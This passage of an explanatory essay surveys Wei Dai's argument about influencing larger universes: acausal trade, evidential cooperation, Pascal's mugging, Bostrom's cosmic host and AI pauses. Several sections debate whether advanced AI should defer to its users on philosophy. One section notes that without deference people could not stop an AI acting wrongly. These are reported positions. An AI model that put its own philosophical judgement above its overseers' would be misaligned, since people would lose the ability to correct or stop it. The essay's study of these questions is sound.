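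Normalising also affects the size of the gain. With the invented credences above and Dai's even odds, the views that favour the large universe have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, and the others have an expected value of 1. Dividing each view's values by its expected value and then averaging across views makes the large universe worth about 8 times as much as the small one. That is much closer to the critic's 5 than to Dai's 100, but it applies to a person who averages over views, while Dai's claim was about the delegates who already favour larger universes.

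### What resources here would fetch in trade

The critic also had an argument that does not depend on any of these ratios. If acausal trade works, our descendants could use resources here to benefit agents elsewhere, who would in return benefit the universes that our descendants care about. In a frictionless market, the value of our resources to us would then depend on what all the traders together would give for them, not on how much we ourselves care about a universe of this size.

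The critic compared this to a shoemaker deciding how many hours to work. The shoemaker considers what shoes sell for, not how many they would like to own. Similarly, a total utilitarian who thinks our universe is worth a hundredth of a larger one should still want ours settled if others would give a lot in exchange for it. To estimate how much they would give, we would need to consider the preferences of everyone who controls astronomical resources, weighted by what those resources are worth. Our own preferences are some evidence about theirs, but the full range is probably wider, which gives us less reason to neglect small universes.

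The critic thought larger universes were hard to influence except by trade. Many of the other routes on Dai's list seemed to the critic so unlikely to work that multiplying their value by 5 would not make them important.

Dai replied that the critic was comparing these routes with a future in which acausal trade already takes place. Dai instead compared them with the value of creating good lives in our universe, because Dai did not think that acausal trade was much more likely to work than the other routes, and because the post was mainly for people who had not seriously considered influencing other universes. Dai thought that these people included even the philosophers Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, unless they had considered it privately.

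The two positions are compatible. If trade works, most of what a total utilitarian gains from our universe may well come from larger ones, as Dai suggested. The critic argues that the gain would be limited by how much influence we can get in exchange for our resources, and that influencing a larger universe may take a lot of them.

### Specialised universes

*Universes can specialize*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that under such a system each universe should make whatever it has a comparative advantage in. Suppose we want as many "widgets" as possible, but our universe is poorly suited to making them and better suited to making "diamonds". Some other universe may be excellent for widgets and contain people who want diamonds. If acausal trade goes well, our descendants would mostly fill our universe with diamonds, and others would make widgets for us.

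A universe can have a comparative advantage even if it is worse at everything. As an invented example, suppose ours can make 10 widgets or 10 diamonds, and a larger one can make 1,000 widgets or 100 diamonds. Without trade, we get 10 widgets and they get 100 diamonds. If we make 10 diamonds and they use 5% of their universe for widgets, we get 50 widgets and they get 105 diamonds, so both sides gain. But we get only 50 of the 1,000 widgets their universe could make, so a universe can be enormously valuable to us even if we can trade for only a small part of it.

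*Universes can specialize* qualifies the comparison with a market. Everyone might do better by pursuing a compromise between all their values, in which case comparative advantage may not matter. People might also honour deals, like Tom's with Eve, that give them more power if the stakes turn out to be higher. A trader elsewhere who badly wants something made in our universe will not necessarily pay much for it, because others here could also offer to make it, which would drive the price down to the cost of production.

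Some agents may want an entire universe arranged in a particular way without caring about its size, so using a large one would be wasteful when a small one would do. The post suggests that if a tenth of universes are dramatically better for most goods, the rest may be used mainly to satisfy such preferences.

Several experts gave their reactions to the post when asked. Anthony DiGiovanni thought people working on acausal trade already knew the main idea and took it as a baseline. Emery Cooper found it plausible that universes with different physical laws should specialise a good deal, but also expected compromise goods to be important. Many values concern groups of complex minds, so one such group could partly satisfy several of these values at once.

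The comments were more sceptical. One reader objected that division of labour depends on moving goods to the people who want them, which is impossible between universes. The author replied that trade is worthwhile for anyone who cares about what exists elsewhere, even if they never see it. The reader doubted that such universes exist and would take little satisfaction in speculating about them. Another reader doubted that we could learn what distant civilisations value, and thought most minds might converge on similar values, which would leave little to trade.

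One commenter objected that trade requires one side's choice to change what the other does. If nothing passes between universes, our choice can't affect what the others produce, so making diamonds instead of widgets leaves us with fewer widgets. The author replied that a civilisation which can simulate others can choose to cooperate only with those that cooperate in return. Our choice would then determine what accurate predictors expect of us, and so how they treat us. The commenter answered that societies which sacrifice their own interests in this way would be rare, so there might be few partners. The author did not try to settle whether acausal cooperation is feasible, and said that readers could treat the whole post as conditional on that assumption.

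### Cooperation through similar decisions

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on correlated decisions rather than the reciprocity involved in trade. For example, two copies of a program might play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, both should cooperate. Causal decision theory, as usually understood, recommends defecting because neither choice causes the other.

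Caspar Oesterheld applied this reasoning to civilisations across a multiverse in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). If we take the values of others into account, those who reason as we do are more likely to take ours into account. Oesterheld argued that to get the full benefit, all the collaborators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. They need not return favours directly, since A could help B, who helps C, who helps A.

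Cooperation can also have a cost, because our choice is evidence about people who share our values too. If we stop working directly for our own values, they probably will as well. Suppose that every civilisation can make either one unit of what it values or k units of what a different group values. Let N be the number of other civilisations that share our values and M the number in the different group. If our cooperating raises the chance that each of them cooperates by p and q respectively, then it pays when

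k × q × M > 1 + p × N

The left side is what we expect to gain from the different group, and the right side is what we and those who share our values give up. If N and M are equal and very large, the condition is roughly q/p > 1/k. If others can make three times as much of what we value, our choice has to influence them at least a third as much as it influences people who share our values. Even researchers who favour ECL disagree about how large q/p is.

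In the 2018 thread, a commenter asked whether Dai had seen Oesterheld's proposal. Dai had, but considered it a special case of acausal trade, because an older wiki article on acausal trade already listed similarity as one way for agents to predict each other. *Universes can specialize* mentions the distinction but treats it as unimportant to its argument, since a civilisation that relied on correlation would probably still simulate many other universes to find out what their inhabitants want.

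## What the argument asks of advanced AI and of people now

Nobody today can search for larger universes, so the immediate questions in Dai's argument are who will eventually decide whether to try and how well they will reason. Dai wants us to protect and improve our civilisation's philosophical competence, meaning its ability to reach right answers and notice wrong ones on questions that experiments cannot settle.

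### Questions without feedback

A civilisation that settles its own galaxies can check much of its work, such as whether its computers run and whether the people in them seem happy. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* argues that influencing larger universes raises more questions for which no such feedback seems possible. Dai lists several mistakes that could each waste a "more-than-astronomical" amount of value:

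- failing to realise that we could affect larger universes
- miscalculating the expected value of trying
- misjudging the worth of strange things in those universes
- choosing the wrong way to escape into them or influence them

Even a civilisation that is good at philosophy could easily make one of these mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that it had an 80% chance of avoiding each of the four, independently of the others. It would then have only about a 41% chance of avoiding them all. It might also never find out that it had made a mistake. A civilisation that made the first one, for example, could fill its universe with happy lives and think it had succeeded completely.

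In a later discussion, Dai saw a significant chance that we will get lucky and won't need very difficult philosophy to reach a fairly good future. For example, influencing larger universes may turn out to be impossible or not worthwhile, in which case we lose nothing by never working out how to do it.

### What a superintelligence should aim for

Dai sees the arrival of advanced AI as the best opportunity to improve our philosophical competence. Dai wants AI that shares our values and whose philosophical competence keeps pace with its other abilities. Such an AI could help correct its users' philosophical errors, whereas one that merely deferred to its users would act on those errors.

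The third mistake on Dai's list shows why shared values may not be enough. AI researchers speak of an ontological shift when a goal that makes sense in one picture of the world has to be applied in a very different one. Suppose we ask a superintelligence to create happy human lives, and it discovers a universe that contains no brains and nothing much like time. Some process there might be as valuable as a happy life, but the instruction gives no way to tell. Our intuitions may not help either, because we formed them in familiar conditions.

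A detailed blueprint for the future would therefore be risky. Dai mentions two that some people might consider good enough. One is a universe-wide simulation based on "fun theory", an account by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky of what would make life in a utopia worth living. The other is to eliminate suffering. Either might do a great deal of good in our universe, but a superintelligence with only that goal would have no reason to look for anything better elsewhere. On Dai's argument, its goals should let it work out what is valuable, which is safe only if it is good at doing so.

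### Deference to humans

Dai's main critic in the 2018 thread agreed that we will miss most of the available value if we never reach philosophical maturity, but thought this was true even without larger universes. For example, a utilitarian would still need to discover the best way to organise matter. Dai replied that some people think we already know enough to make good use of this universe, or will learn enough by default, and that both beliefs are less plausible if we also hope to gain value from larger universes. The critic accepted this as a further argument for philosophical competence, but already found the case for it fairly solid.

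They disagreed more about deference. The critic pointed out that an AI can defer to people without being bound by their present opinions, because people could still deliberate, learn and change themselves, or build a new AI that is better at philosophy and put it in charge. According to the critic, most people in AI have this kind of deference in mind, and few want AI to defer forever to humans as they are now.

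Dai doubted that most people would use this freedom well if their AI excelled at almost everything except philosophy and left that to them. Human values may not hold up in conditions very different from those in which they formed. With powerful AI to help them, people might in effect attack their own values and never recover. Or they might get stuck at a level of understanding too low to gain anything from larger universes, and never feel the need for a better philosopher. In the meantime, they might cause so much suffering that nothing could later make up for it. Dai thought the best protection was for the first advanced AIs to be very good at philosophy already, or to become so as their other abilities grow.

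The critic replied that there are many ways to get people to do something they would not choose, and that one could just as well build an AI that does not defer to them about how to deliberate. Dai regarded that as a philosophical question too, and was happy to adopt the critic's version if it was easier or safer.

The critic still did not see why early philosophical errors matter much compared with other influences on the future, and asked for a clear statement of the case, ideally with numbers. Dai agreed to think about it, but would be more motivated if other readers also said they could not follow the earlier explanations. Dai never estimated in the thread how likely people are to get stuck, or how much value would be lost if they did. Without such an estimate, it is hard to say how much effort should go into philosophical competence rather than other work on AI safety.

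### Recognising good philosophy

Deference matters most when a superintelligence and its users disagree. An extreme case is the commenter's fear that a superintelligence might use nearly all reachable energy on something that looks like waste. People will probably stop an AI that defers to them even if it is right, but without that deference they have no way to stop it if it is wrong. The commenter hoped that few actions are vastly important, take a lot of resources and are also hard to explain.

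An AI of the kind Dai wants could try to persuade people, but they would need to be able to tell good philosophy from philosophy that merely sounds good. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, discusses two ways round this problem. (The name is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.)

One proposal relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on which conclusions they reach. This might produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than their graders, and those AIs could then grade the next generation, and so on. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

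In the other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best in areas where we can check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones philosophical questions. But the methods that work best in those areas may not work best in philosophy. In ethics, an AI might also need the right intuitions to start from.

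Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that we could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and expects AIs to get closer to those answers than humans do even if we can't. But AIs only somewhat better than the best human philosophers would probably still lose most of the future's expected value, because philosophers are so far from agreeing on the hardest questions. This supports Dai's view that ordinary competence may not be enough.

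Dai is less optimistic about the timing. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 Forethought interview, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. In November 2025 comments on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai had named three risks of trying to close such a gap. The work might make AIs more capable in general, since philosophy requires precise reasoning and noticing confusion. There might not be enough time for it to make much difference. And making an AI look philosophically competent may be much easier than making it so, which would give people false confidence.

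### Pascal's mugging

Arguments that depend on enormous stakes often remind people of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. A stranger threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You are almost sure the stranger is lying. But if the number is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability that the threat is real seems to show that you should pay.

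Dai was not sure whether the 2018 argument is a case of Pascal's mugging. A solution to Pascal's mugging might also show that we should not try to leave our simulation, but Dai did not think this was highly likely because the two cases are so different. Dai also pointed out that the post's proposal is to get into a position where we can find out what the right thing to do is, which is not equivalent to paying the mugger.

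Yudkowsky has complained that people now use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable proposal with high stakes, even if it is not especially improbable. Tomasik's paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes this complaint while describing concern for the far future as a mild form of Pascal's mugging. By Yudkowsky's standard, Dai's argument is a mugging only if its chance of being right is tiny. Dai does not say how likely Tegmark's ensemble is, so readers have to judge this.

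One commenter on the 2018 post suggested testing a Pascal's mugger by tossing a coin repeatedly and asking the mugger to control how it lands. A fraud's credibility would fall exponentially with the number of tosses. If your concern for large numbers grows no faster than exponentially, enough tosses will soon let you dismiss the threat. A hundred tosses that each halved the mugger's credibility would reduce it by a factor of about 10^30. No feasible number of tosses could offset a threat to 3^^^3 lives, so the defence works only if we can't care that much about such numbers. The commenter admitted that this might be too convenient. It is also hard to see how we could run a similar test on a larger universe.

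### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers a similar situation but gives different advice. The "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. It might include simulators, advanced civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because we may be living in a simulation and the universe may be infinite or one of many. Some of the host's members might have abilities that are impossible under our physical laws, like the inhabitants of Dai's larger universes.

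The host may follow its own norms, and Bostrom argues that we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect them. He compares our position to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to overrule them.

Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the host and does not assert itself too much. He warns that approaching the host with a "hard maximizing mindset" may be wrong, and that the host may judge how we reach our decisions as well as what we decide. Dai's superintelligence, by contrast, would look for whatever maximises the expected value of its effects on base universes. One method Dai lists is exploiting flaws in the simulators' psychology, which conflicts with being a good citizen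 in Bostrom's sense.

Dai wants AI to correct us, while Bostrom suggests that we and our AI may have reason to defer to the host. If there are objective moral truths, the host is probably better at finding them than we are, since it knows more than we do about almost everything else. Because we can only guess at its views, Bostrom suggests keeping our options open until we know more, which is close to Dai's advice. But Bostrom adds that waiting may not be enough, because our descendants might learn what the host wants and still refuse to do it.

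Bostrom also thinks the host may prefer AIs that can satisfy their goals with modest resources, since they are easier to cooperate with. Human values seem to be like this. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A total utilitarian who values galaxies in proportion to their number would be indifferent between the two, and would take the gamble for a prize of 101. Dai's argument is strongest for people who think this way, but the host might not want a new AI that shared their values.

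All this advice depends on what the host is like. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's idea needs better support for its assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens want and whether their thinking would converge.

### What to do now

The critic in the 2018 thread thought Dai's argument makes little difference in the short term. Consider someone with 50% credence in a theory on which infinite universes matter overwhelmingly and 50% in one on which all universes matter. On the critic's view, that person should probably still start by securing this universe's resources, because they could later trade them or use them to explore other ways of influencing larger universes.

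A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that most expected value probably lies beyond our finite universe, but thought the practical implications were minor. In the commenter's view, we should keep humanity alive, build safe AI and move people's values towards total hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. The last recommendation does not fit well with Dai's position, because settling on one moral theory now may lock in the kind of philosophical mistake that he wants our descendants to be able to correct.

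Dai's priorities differ most from these on the timing of advanced AI. In the 2025 comments, Dai called pausing or stopping AI development plan A, and work on AI's philosophical competence part of plan B. Dai would prefer to attempt that work when humans are much smarter on average and better understand what philosophical reasoning is. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* suggests that short pauses may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI could go wrong in so many separate ways.

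Bostrom worries most about long pauses. He thinks the host would probably dislike any delay that greatly raises the risk that we never build superintelligence. He contrasts a six-month pause by a developer with a year's lead, who stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, with a six-month worldwide moratorium imposed by governments. The developer's pause is likely to end because competitors are catching up, but the political support and institutions behind the moratorium may grow until it becomes permanent. If a delay does not increase the risk of never building superintelligence, Bostrom thinks the host may want us to solve alignment first.

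Larger universes alone would be a weak reason for a long pause, because no one can say much about the probabilities. A critic of Dai's work on the nature of philosophy worried that people might pose an unsolvable problem and then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as AI pauses. But Dai's case for a pause does not depend on larger universes, because the 2025 list also includes AI manipulating people, power corrupting those who gain it through AI, and the concentration of resources.

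### Reception

Many readers have admired the 2018 post, but few seem to have built on it. In the *2018 Review*, LessWrong's vote on the best posts of that year, only 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part. Dai's post was one of the 75 they evaluated, and it does not appear to have finished near the top. The organisers thought the rankings were accurate only to within about ten places.

One reviewer at first considered the subject "above my paygrade" and worried that a philosophical mistake could doom a person or a universe for silly reasons. The reviewer still thought that nobody with a present-day human brain should try to influence other universes on a large scale, but now thought philosophical competence might be one of humanity's most important goals. The reviewer also suggested, with low to moderate confidence, that people can start becoming the sort of person who could safely be given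 much more power, in a way that anyone simulating them could detect. Another reviewer liked the title as a name for the idea that most of what we value may depend on deeply confusing philosophical problems, but had not tried to develop the idea.

In May 2022 Dai's post was revived in a weekly series on the Effective Altruism Forum, chosen more or less at random from popular LessWrong posts on related subjects. Dai included the subject in the November 2025 list. "Legibilizing" a problem means making it clear enough for other people to understand and take seriously. Dai's main aim in doing this is to make it less likely that company leaders, officials and voters will allow the development of superhuman AI without knowing about important problems.

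A commenter on the list wanted to rank its problems by how plausibly each could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned in the ordinary sense and accepts correction. The longer a problem goes without a plausible story of how it could do so, the more likely it is to be harmless. The commenter called the problem in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* "super-esoteric" and saw no need to solve it before building an aligned AI.

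This is a reasonable way to decide what is urgent, but it is badly suited to the loss that Dai describes, because our descendants might live well for billions of years, with nothing that looks like a catastrophe, and never discover that they could have influenced a larger universe. The commenter's test also assumes that an aligned AI would leave the question open. In the 2018 thread, Dai worried that an AI that defers to people on philosophy might not keep it open, because its users could settle on a wrong answer and never think to ask again.
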